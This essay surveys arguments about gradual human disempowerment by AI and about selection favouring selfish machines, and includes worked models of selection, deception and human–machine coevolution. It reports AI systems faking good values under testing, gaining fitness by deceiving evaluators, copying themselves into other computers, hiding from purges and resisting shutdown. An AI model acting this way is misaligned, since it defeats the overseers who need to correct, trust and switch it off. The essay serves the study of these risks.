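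In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of economic output, and labour's share of output has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century. The economy is therefore mostly people making things for other people. Customers can influence what firms produce because they have money to spend, and most of them earn that money by working. If machines did that work more cheaply, most people would lose their main income and much of their say over production.

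Competition pushes firms to hand decisions over to machines. A company that checks every decision may lose ground to one that lets machines decide. People may also lose skills before machines can take over the work, because students have little reason to learn, and employers little reason to teach, what they expect machines to do soon. People would then depend more on the machines when they arrive.

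Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people stay rich but control less and less of the economy, from a severe one, in which machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many humans cannot afford necessities. To illustrate the mild outcome with invented growth rates, suppose two firms start at the same size. One keeps people in charge and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other leaves its decisions to machines and grows by 10 per cent. After fifty years the first firm is more than eleven times its original size, but its share of the two firms' combined size has fallen from half to about 9 per cent.

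Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which set a rough limit on how destructive a successful one could be. That limit weakens once machines can write, choose and pass on ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and developers trained later models on text that included these posts. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it seems to have lasted because machines could easily reproduce it, whether or not people benefited.

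Finally, governments have needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need helped produce public schooling and the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from obedient machines would have less reason to educate its citizens or fear them.

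Their best evidence for this is the "rentier state", a country that lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on taxing its people. Such governments tend to be less answerable to their citizens. But Norway has remained a democracy through half a century of oil wealth, which suggests that institutions already in place when the money arrives can survive it. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they no longer need, though pensioners can vote and have children who work. Losing economic usefulness would be more dangerous if it happened to nearly everybody at once.

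### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if one of these institutions stops serving people, it can spread the harm to the others, even though institutions also keep one another in check. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise use their growing wealth to weaken the rules that protect human jobs, which would make them wealthier still.

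An attempted remedy may also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose machines take most jobs and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People can then buy what they need, but they rely on the government's payments and it no longer relies on their taxes, which shifts power from them to the government. The income may still be worth having, but it is safe only if citizens can keep control of the government by some means other than their economic weight.

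In this account, humans could hand over control without anyone planning a takeover, as managers cut costs, ministers try to keep up with rival countries, and lonely people enjoy talking to a patient AI companion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could lose its influence for good, and perhaps die out, even if every AI system does what its immediate user asks. They do not call this inevitable and believe people can still intervene, but they say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

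### Would all humans lose power?

The most detailed criticism concerns who ends up with the power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts that wages may vanish but points out that people would still own the companies, land and computers. If machines earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If machines earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down, or governments can tax them. Ownership would probably be very unequal, so a few humans would likely hold most of the power. Kaczynski had described the same possibility, in which a "tiny elite" controls the machines and the masses become superfluous.

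That would be a disaster for most people, but it would not be domination by machines. The critic doubts that the elite would lose power as well. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so dozens of people would have to cooperate, rather than millions. If their machines were honest, these people could also ask them whether the elite was about to lose control. The critic guesses that total human disempowerment by trustworthy machines is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by untrustworthy machines.

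Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated the point about ownership. They cite the writer Beren Millidge, who observed that England's landed aristocrats owned most of what mattered at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owners can lose their position during rapid growth, but because the entrepreneurs were human, it leaves open whether owners could lose it to machines they own.

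Defenders of the paper, including some of its authors, have added two replies in debate. First, they argue that chief executives and prime ministers already have less freedom than they seem to. These leaders mostly do what their institution requires, so they may remove human judgement if the institution would gain from it. Second, they offer a thought experiment in which two teams of humans and machines compete and only the more powerful team survives. One team tells its machines to win at any cost, and the other tells them to win while keeping the humans in charge. The reckless team is likely to win, and its humans are likely to lose control.

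The thought experiment depends on the rule that only one team survives. If both can survive, the careful team may end up smaller but still in charge of its own affairs, like the slower firm in the example above. The extra instruction might also be only a slight handicap, since an owner can let machines run a business without supervision and still keep the right to its profits. This reply is weaker the more ruthless competition between companies and states turns out to be.

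The critic also built a stronger version of the argument and found it more convincing than expected. It assumes about twenty leading AI companies and machines that do not seek power but are not fully honest. People come to prefer flattering systems to truthful ones, and adopt beliefs that excuse letting machines spend resources on their own projects. Those who object use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks. This version no longer requires every leader to ignore a clear warning, because most of the machines have stopped giving one. But it still assumes that machines stay slightly untrustworthy for years, even though millions of capable AI systems are available to work on fixing this.

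Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account feedback loops only ever make things worse and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to organise resistance, and states to diverge in how they adopt AI. The belief that machines are about to take over could also cause upheaval before they are able to, just as a sound bank fails if enough customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money.

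This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone can predict the outcome from present trends. It also makes Simon's unnoticed transition look unlikely, given how much people already argue about AI. It is less clear whether resistance would succeed. Simon thought a general uprising improbable because people seldom revolt while their lives are improving. The Luddites did resist, but soldiers and hangmen defeated them. Jedlička shows that events may take a different course from the one first expected, and that some of the alternatives could be worse.

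In a comment on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He too compared it to the decline of the aristocracy, which few people now regret. But the aristocrats kept the rights of ordinary citizens when they lost their privileges, and nothing in the argument so far guarantees that humans would keep similar rights.

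### Delegating a task and losing the way back

Not every use of AI is a surrender of control. People constantly delegate to doctors, accountants and elected representatives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term permanent disempowerment only for cases where humans have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to regain it. A machine could do nearly all the work without permanently disempowering people, as long as they could still change its goals or replace it.

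Suppose a hospital leaves diagnosis to an AI system. In the first year, its doctors could resume the work within days. After ten years they would be out of practice, and the hospital might need months to retrain them while patients waited. After forty years the doctors who had made diagnoses without the system would have retired, and there might be nobody to teach their successors. The hospital would always have the legal right to switch the system off, but doing so would be an inconvenience at first and would eventually cause many deaths. The arrangement becomes domination when switching the system off would do so much harm that the hospital would put up with almost anything the system did.

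The hospital could help its doctors keep their diagnostic skills by having some of them diagnose without the machine every week. This would slow the work and perhaps lead to errors that the machine would have avoided, so a hospital under financial pressure would be tempted to stop.

In 2026, people could still switch off some very capable AI systems. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government that year ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. Simon's worry about scattered servers did not apply because one company controlled the models and chose to obey. But customers could turn to older models or other companies. Switching off every advanced AI system at once would be much harder, and no government has tried it.

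### What people were delegating in 2025 and 2026

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the best measurements of ordinary use. They used an automated tool to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, without exposing the private text. They looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

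Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and it supplied exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. The users appeared to send the messages almost unchanged and came back for the next one. A few later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Other users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

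Among conversations that users chose to submit as feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The mix of people submitting feedback may have changed, so the rise may not apply to users in general. Users also rated the moderate and severe cases more favourably than average. This is more worrying than the rise, because training an assistant to please people in the short run could make it more likely to take over their judgement.

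Sharma and colleagues don't treat every form of reliance as a loss. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a satellite navigation device has lost a skill but is no less able to live by their own values. Deferring to an adviser isn't necessarily harmful either. Their figures describe single conversations, mostly about private life, so they are good evidence that some people willingly hand over personal decisions, but almost no evidence about whether companies or governments could do without AI.

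Delegation had gone much further inside the AI industry, where by late 2026 machines wrote most of the code at the leading companies and did a growing share of the research. But the share of code that machines write is a poor guide to dependence, because a company whose engineers can still understand and repair everything is much safer than one whose engineers can't, even if machines write 90 per cent of the code at both.

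Research may also be harder to hand over than programming. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, since the result is better evidence about AI in 2026 than about the long run.

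### If institutions set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI will keep improving quickly and will transform the world, but they argue that its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. They reject the idea that capable machines will spread unchecked through a passive society. Machines may soon find promising drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions so that the benefits arrive sooner, and to make society better able to withstand failures.

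Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had described the world they expect in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that the largest economic and social effects would take decades, that people and organisations would remain mostly in control, and that more and more of people's work would consist of controlling AI. This answers the hospital problem directly, because people whose job is to supervise a machine have a reason to keep the skills they need to correct it.

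Gradual disempowerment can still happen at a slow pace, and a change spread over sixty years may be harder to notice than one that takes six. Slowness helps only if people use the time to keep or rebuild their ability to take decisions back. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a quick loss of control is less likely, but they say they do not know what comes after the world they describe.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Most of these would rise on either view, because people would delegate a great deal under both. Observing what happens when people try to keep or recover control would be more useful.

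| What to observe | If control is slipping away | If institutions keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that insist on human review of major decisions | They lose business to companies that drop it | They survive, because customers, insurers or regulators want the review |
| Countries where taxes on wages shrink | Governments become less responsive to voters | Voters can still remove governments and win concessions |
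| Laws that limit what AI may decide | AI companies get them weakened as profits grow | Legislators keep and enforce them |
| Attempts to take work back after an AI failure | They become rarer, slower and more expensive | They remain routine |

Without waiting for national statistics, an organisation could measure its own dependence on AI by switching off its AI systems for a day each year and recording how much of the work its staff could still do. Some firms already switch off their main computers to test the backups. If the amount staff could do fell year after year while managers found more reasons to postpone the test, that would be fairly good evidence for Kaczynski's side of the argument.

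## Competition among machines

Keeping staff in practice costs a firm money, so a rival that skips it can charge less. Competition of this kind could also change the machines through selection, in which variants that leave more copies become more common. If the designs that spread fastest serve themselves, later machines will mostly descend from them, even if no engineer wanted this. Butler thought machines evolved by being useful to people, but the modern argument is that usefulness to people will come to matter less than the ability to spread.

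### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out what a population needs to evolve by natural selection. Its members must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must inherit some of what made their parents successful. These conditions don't require genes, so scholars have also applied them to languages, tools and ideas.

The AI safety researcher Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. They will vary because a bank, an army and a household want different things from them. They will differ in success because people adopt some systems and drop others. They will inherit traits because developers usually build a new system by modifying an old one, and even when they train one from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked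 before. Web browsers already evolve in roughly this way. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft replaced it with one built on the same technology as Chrome.

These conditions are easy to meet. Even bicycles meet them, so meeting them is not enough to make a machine dangerous. The danger must come from the traits that selection favours and from what machines with those traits could do.

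### From useful machines to selfish ones

Hendrycks calls a thing's behaviour selfish if it helps the thing spread at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense, and so is a lion that kills a rival's cubs.

He imagines companies giving AI agents broad goals and limits on how to pursue them. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and can also break the law when that is profitable, so it tends to earn more, and other companies copy it. If a company uses two systems, one easy to switch off and the other deeply embedded in its daily operations, it will probably drop the first when it wants to get rid of something. After many such decisions, most of the remaining systems will be hard to switch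 off, though nobody intended this.

Hendrycks expects the same of armies, since a country that holds back its military AI may fall behind one that doesn't. The argument seems stronger for armies than for companies, because hostile armies have no shared authority over them like the courts that can punish a company whose agent breaks the law.

His historical evidence comes from AI itself. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Its successors taught themselves to play, which made them stronger and more versatile but much harder to understand, and later language models had abilities that their developers hadn't predicted. Developers accepted this loss of transparency because the newer systems performed better. That is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety property, but a system can be opaque without being selfish.

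### A 5 per cent handicap

Selection can favour selfish machines even when they differ only slightly from helpful ones. For example, two variants of a machine might be alike except that one spends 5 per cent of its resources on helping humans and the other spends everything on making copies. In each round of copying, the helpful variant's growth factor is 0.95 times the other's. If they start in equal numbers, there will be 0.95^*n* helpers for every non-helper after *n* rounds, however fast the two are growing.

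| Rounds of copying | Helpers for every 100 non-helpers | Helpers' share of all machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 60 | 37% |
| 50 | 8 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.6% |

The helpers take a century to become this rare if each round is a yearly product cycle, but only about four days if they are programs that copy themselves every hour.

The example leaves out any reward for helping. If customers reward each helper by letting it make 6 per cent more copies, its growth becomes 0.95 × 1.06, or 1.007 times that of the other variant, and after 100 rounds helpers outnumber non-helpers two to one. The reward has to go to helpers in particular, a condition that *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) derives in a fuller model. The example also does not show that anyone comes to harm. The non-helpers could just be useless, and they would threaten humans only if they took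 something humans needed and humans could not stop them.

### Kinship and reciprocity

Animals sometimes help one another to their own disadvantage, so perhaps machines would evolve to do the same. Hendrycks considers the main ways such help evolves and doubts that any would protect humans.

One basis for cooperation is reciprocity. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed, and may need the favour returned another night. Reciprocity works only while the other party has something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and Hendrycks thinks machines far more capable than humans would likewise gain little from cooperating with humans. Such machines might still cooperate with one another.

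Another is kinship. A gene for helping relatives spreads if *r* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *B* is the benefit to the relative, and *C* is the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between a machine and a human *r* is practically zero, so no benefit is large enough. Hendrycks notes that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Two copies of the same program are as closely related as possible, so kinship would encourage machines of one lineage, a family that shares a design and passes it on, to side with each other.

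Selection between groups doesn't help either, unless groups that include humans do better than groups made up only of machines. Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent machines will be more moral. For this to protect us, moral truths would have to be discoverable through reason, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the machines would have to act on them. A machine that aimed to maximize pleasure in the world might decide that humans take up too much space and energy.

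These are good reasons not to expect kindness to evolve by itself, but weaker reasons to doubt that people can make it advantageous, as the customers in the example did. Hendrycks himself proposes several countermeasures, and allows that unprecedented coordination between companies and countries could thwart natural selection.

### Breeding and going feral

The fullest reply is *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish machines will follow. Those conditions cover both a farmer choosing which bull to breed from and lions fighting on the savannah. They argue that Hendrycks uses this broad sense of selection to show that AI will evolve, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

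They use a framework by the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. A population is more or less Darwinian depending on, for example, how accurately its members copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features rather than luck. In a typical case, small random changes pass from parents to offspring and the population improves gradually. AI development is far from this case because engineers make large changes, sometimes start again from scratch, and borrow freely from competitors, which tangles the lines of descent. Above all, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they decide which systems to keep.

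Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to domestic animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Dog breeders have long killed or refused to breed dogs that attack people. The competition to reproduce was as ruthless as in the wild, but it had the opposite result, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. AI companies likewise decide which systems to develop and release, and a system that sought power would be a poor candidate.

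Suppose that developers act as breeders in the two-variant example, finding some of the non-helpers after each round of copying and turning them into helpers. If they convert 1 per cent of the non-helpers each time, the helpers' share settles at 20 per cent, and if they convert 4 per cent, it settles at 80 per cent. The long-run share is the fraction converted divided by the 5 per cent by which helping reduces copying. If developers convert 5 per cent or more, the helpers take over completely. Fairly modest human effort can thus overcome selection against helping, provided that helping reduces copying only slightly and developers can recognise the machines that don't help.

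Boudry and Friederich answer the objection that market competition would overwhelm the breeders by arguing that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. Airlines that neglect safety lose customers and face lawsuits. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the costs helped to bankrupt it. But airline customers fly on the planes themselves, while an AI system may harm people who had no part in buying it. The buyers' wish for safety does much less to protect those people. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to go wrong, and that its developers understand it less well. They reply that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding heredity, although this sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

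A clever machine might see what its breeders wanted and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich call this objection nearly circular, because the machine must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. For natural selection to be responsible, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but the motive to deceive could arise without selection. If instrumental convergence is right, a machine with an ordinary goal might have a reason to deceive people who would change that goal.

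Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and competed for computing power and money, blind selection could produce machines that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger. They add that very intelligent machines might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance. That would make the process less Darwinian but wouldn't put humans back in charge.

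### What buyers and armies want

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated machines are not necessarily safe. Some people bred the American Bully XL for aggression, and an army that selects its most lethal AI systems is doing something similar. How reassuring their reply is therefore depends on who selects the machines.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels pressed this point in a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI". According to the abstract in The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think Boudry and Friederich assume too much central control. Once a company publishes a model, anyone can copy and modify it. The company may have selected for docility, but a social media platform may then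 select for versions that keep people watching. A criminal may select for versions that get past security filters.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that domestication has always involved many breeders with different tastes. Thousands of them produced the many kinds of dog, and in his view similar variety among AI systems makes it less likely that they will all turn into one dangerous type. If someone breeds a machine to do harm, he argues, the fault lies with human intentions, as it does with addictive cigarettes.

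This shows that having many selectors does not make selection blind. It is weaker evidence that the result will be safe, because different buyers can want some of the same things. Nearly every company would like a system that needs less supervision, and nearly every army would like a weapon that the enemy can't disable. A weapon selected for this trait may also be harder for its owner to disable.

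Müller and his co-authors see a further problem with the analogy. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of their paper by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers selected animals for traits that left human control intact, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may erode it. Breeding cows for milk, for example, does not make them better at escaping. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. He is right that ability alone does not create a desire to escape. But chess programs plan only moves on the board, so they are weak evidence about agents that can write software and operate other computers.

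### What breeders can see

Boudry sent a condensed version of his case to the journal that had published the paper. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. The arithmetic supports their point about rare failures. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A system with that failure rate would still fail about 300 times in a million tasks. This estimate also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the tests.

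In *What Does AI Want?*, a further response, Boudry conceded the point about outward behaviour but said it was true of all breeding until recently. Unlike a dog at a show, which can't work out what the judges want and behave well only in the ring, some language models can tell when someone is testing them. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) argues that models under evaluation therefore face pressure to fake good values, since those that fail will not reproduce.

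If non-helpers in the two-variant example can pass as helpers half the time, they collect half of the 6 per cent reward on average. The helpers then no longer win, and after 100 rounds the non-helpers outnumber them by nearly ten to one.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies the same problem in a model where machines design their own successors. The amount of program *n* in the next generation is

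*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*)

Here *y*ₘ(*t*) is the amount of program *m* at time *t*, and *Q*ₙₘ is the chance that *m* will design *n* as its successor. The fitness of *m*, *f*ₘ, is how much computing power humans give its descendants. Humans control *f*, but *Q* depends on the programs. Harris proves that average fitness need not rise, since a successful program may design poor successors. A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does.

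Fitness rises to the highest level within reach if that level is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which keeps copying itself unchanged. The best designs are then never lost, and their copies outgrow everything else. Harris applies this to a case in which fitness is real ability plus success at deceiving human evaluators, so selection favours both. An honest program with an ability of 10 has a fitness of 10, but an equally able one that gains 3 points by deception has a fitness of 13 and takes over.

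Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks, without human judgement. That should work for skills such as programming, but it is hard to devise an objective test of whether a machine would obey a shutdown order. The model also leaves out machines that communicate or adjust their designs to what humans do, so it may understate how well machines could deceive.

Boudry denies that today's language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings has more offspring because it fools birds, but he says a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives. He thinks models appear to deceive because they imitate human writing, and that companies train this out when they find it. He may be right about where the behaviour came from. But companies learn from users' reactions when they build the next model, and Sharma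 and colleagues found favourable ratings for risky conversations. Such ratings could already be helping to spread behaviour that pleases people without benefiting them, even if no model intends it. Boudry also cites rising scores on alignment tests as evidence that domestication is working. Carlsmith's warning about quiet periods applies here too, since the models may only be getting better at passing tests.

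### Copying without supervision

In Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, blind selection produced parasites, and then parasites that lived on those parasites, without anyone designing them. The programs were safely confined, and the most advanced AI systems still evolve under human control. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, coding agents rewrite their own software, but which agents produce successors depends largely on how well they do on programming tests that humans chose. Boudry compares the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to bacteria in a dish.

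Müller and colleagues accept that AI is not yet evolving in the wild, but they think it could start to soon. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which systems broke into computers and installed copies of themselves. Evolution also requires the copies to vary and pass on their differences. A system that can both copy itself and rewrite its own software would meet that condition.

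Trying to stamp out such a population could make it harder to kill, as antibiotics can with bacteria. Suppose a million copies are loose and 100 of them are good at hiding. A purge destroys 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the good hiders, leaving about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 good hiders. If the survivors grow back to a million in the same proportions and a second purge destroys the same share of each kind, about 96 per cent of the remaining copies will be good hiders. The second purge leaves more than 20 times as many copies alive as the first.

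Boudry accepts this and thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and he would use docile AI to hunt the feral kind. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, or predators their prey, though he acknowledges in a footnote that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He attributes this to the animals being dumb and says feral machines would have to compete with domesticated ones, so he, like Andrew, is relying on loyal machines.

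Both sides of this debate support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would first need a measurable way to tell when a system can evolve. They argue that testing the model's abilities would not be enough, because the capacity to evolve may lie in the software around the model.

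## A model of humans and machines that need each other

An AI program that escaped human supervision and began copying itself would still run on hardware that people build, power and repair. Butler thought machines would treat people kindly for as long as this sort of need lasted. In *Artificial Life* (1991), the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin described the same relationship for the computer age. They observed that computer viruses already reproduced but changed mainly because programmers rewrote them. They expected more capable artificial organisms to begin in a similar partnership, with people redesigning them for the benefit of both. The partnership could end if people let the machines control their own designs, making them "self-modifying, autonomous tools".

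But needing someone gives little reason to treat them well, since a tapeworm needs its host and still harms it. In November 2026 Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT tested Butler's hope with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Suppose one lineage of machines cures diseases, and the healthier human population can then maintain more machines. If people maintain every lineage alike, the helpful lineage uses its own resources to produce a benefit that its rivals share without contributing, and it loses ground to them. Selection favours helping only if people treat the helpers better than the rest.

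### Helping as insurance

Lo and Zhao think helpers could get this better treatment after breakdowns. Copies of an AI system often share software, data centres and power supplies, so one fault can stop them all at once. They then need people to restart them, and people may begin with the ones that have been useful.

The model runs in cycles of training and use, each lasting three months to a year. In each cycle, a machine either does something useful for humans, such as public health work, or puts all its resources into making copies of itself. Helping uses a fraction *c* of those resources. Machines in a lineage inherit the same tendency to help, so in a lineage with a helpful share of 0.2, a fifth of the machines are helping at any time.

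In each cycle there is a chance *p* of a shock that hits every machine. Humans then restore each helpful machine with probability *s* and each self-serving one with probability 1 − *s*. At *s* = 1 they restore every helpful machine and no self-serving ones, and at *s* = 0.5 they are equally likely to restore either kind. The table gives the average number of machines that each machine leaves to the next cycle. *m* is the number of copies that a self-serving machine makes in a normal cycle, h_H is what human restoration adds after a shock, and h_A is what the machines can restore by themselves.

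| | After a shock | In a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful machine | *s* × h_H + h_A | *m* × (1 − *c*) |
| Self-serving machine | (1 − *s*) × h_H + h_A | *m* |

Helping therefore slows copying a little in every normal cycle but allows machines to be restored after a shock. Suppose that helping slows a machine's copying by 10 per cent, people restore only the helpers, machines cannot repair themselves, and one shock comes in 50 cycles. A lineage that never helps dies out in the shock, while one that always helps survives intact, but after 49 normal cycles it is only 0.9^49, or 0.6 per cent, of the size it would have reached without helping or a shock. If a fifth of the machines help, the lineage loses four-fifths of its members in the shock but only 2 per cent of its growth in each normal cycle. It ends at 0.2 × 0.98^49, or about 7 per cent, of that size, 13 times as large as the lineage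 that always helps.

### How much helping selection favours

Over many cycles, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth outnumbers all the others. In the simple case above, that average is *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*) plus a constant, where *f* is the helpful share. It is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*, which means the lineage devotes a fraction *cf* = *p* of its resources to helping. For example, if the chance of a shock is 2 per cent, the lineage does best in the long run by devoting 2 per cent of its resources to protecting itself against one.

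People make mistakes, however, and machines may be able to repair themselves. If humans provide only restoration, with no rewards in normal cycles, the share that selection favours is

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(h_A/h_H)/*r*

where *r* = 2*s* − 1 measures how much likelier humans are to restore a helpful machine than a self-serving one. A result below zero counts as zero, and a result above one counts as one. Lo and Zhao call *p*/*c* the hedge, because it is what helping is worth as insurance. The term with 1 − *s* is leakage, the loss of incentive when self-serving machines get restored by mistake. The term with h_A/h_H is substitution, the loss of incentive when machines can do for themselves what they would otherwise have to earn from people.

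With a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a 10 per cent cost of helping, the formula gives these results.

| Accuracy of human targeting | Machines' own repair capacity relative to humans' | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
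| 95% | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Helping disappears once the machines can do about a fifth of the repair that humans can provide, however accurate people are. Even if the machines cannot repair themselves at all, helping lasts only if people are right more than about 86 per cent of the time. People may fall well short of that, given that Sharma and colleagues found favourable ratings for conversations that risked undermining users' judgement.

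Because of the hedge term, engineers who halve the chance of a shared failure, from 2 to 1 per cent, also halve the largest helpful share that restoration can support, from 0.20 to 0.10. Reducing the burden of helping from 10 to 2 per cent would instead raise the favoured share under perfect conditions from 0.20 to 1.

Rewards in normal cycles can do much more than restoration. If each machine that people choose to reward gets a bonus worth a fraction *B* of its normal output, selection favours helping all the time whenever *r* × *B* is at least *c*. At 95 per cent accuracy, *r* is 0.9, so a bonus of about 11 per cent offsets a 10 per cent loss from helping. This holds even if the machines can repair themselves fully, because helpers do at least as well as the others in every cycle. But it requires people to keep control of something that the machines can use to multiply.

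### Enough helping for humans to survive

A favoured share above zero means only that some helping survives, and humans may need more than that. In the model, the growth rate of the human population is

*g* + *L* × [*f* × *b* − (1 − *f*) × *d*]

where *g* is how fast humans would grow without machines, *b* is the good done by helpful activity, and *d* is the damage done by self-serving activity. *L* is the machines' influence, which rises as they become more numerous relative to humans. If *L* can grow without limit, *g* eventually makes no difference. The helpful share must then exceed *d*/(*b* + *d*), or humans will decline as machines multiply.

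If helpful and self-serving acts have equal and opposite effects, the required share of helpful acts is one half. The best case in the table, 0.20, is well below this, with two helpful acts for every eight self-serving ones. It would be enough only if each helpful act did more than four times as much good as a self-serving act did harm. A ceiling on the machines' influence would also lower the required share. But for 0.20 to be enough with equal and opposite effects, the human population's own growth rate would have to exceed 60 per cent of the fastest decline that wholly self-serving machines could cause.

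Lo and Zhao prove that if the helpful share stays below the required level, and machines can outgrow humans without human help, the human population shrinks towards zero. Selection could therefore keep favoring machines that help people even as people died out.

To see how often the helpful share would be high enough, they drew 400,000 random combinations of values, with shock probabilities from 0.1 to 5 per cent, costs of helping from 2 to 50 per cent, and required shares from 0.10 to 0.90. They assumed that machines could not repair themselves and that their influence had no ceiling. The share was high enough in 2.4 per cent of the combinations. Choosing a more favourable range for only one of shocks, costs, accuracy or the required share raised this figure to between 5.5 and 20 per cent, and doing so for all four at once raised it to 99.7 per cent. With the original ranges, adding a 20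 per cent bonus in normal cycles raised it to 36 per cent.

These percentages are not probabilities of survival, because nobody knows how likely the various values are. For example, nobody has a record of shared failures from which to estimate *p*. But the percentages do suggest that restoration after breakdowns gives weak protection by itself, and that rewarding useful machines all the time works better.

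### A race between two populations

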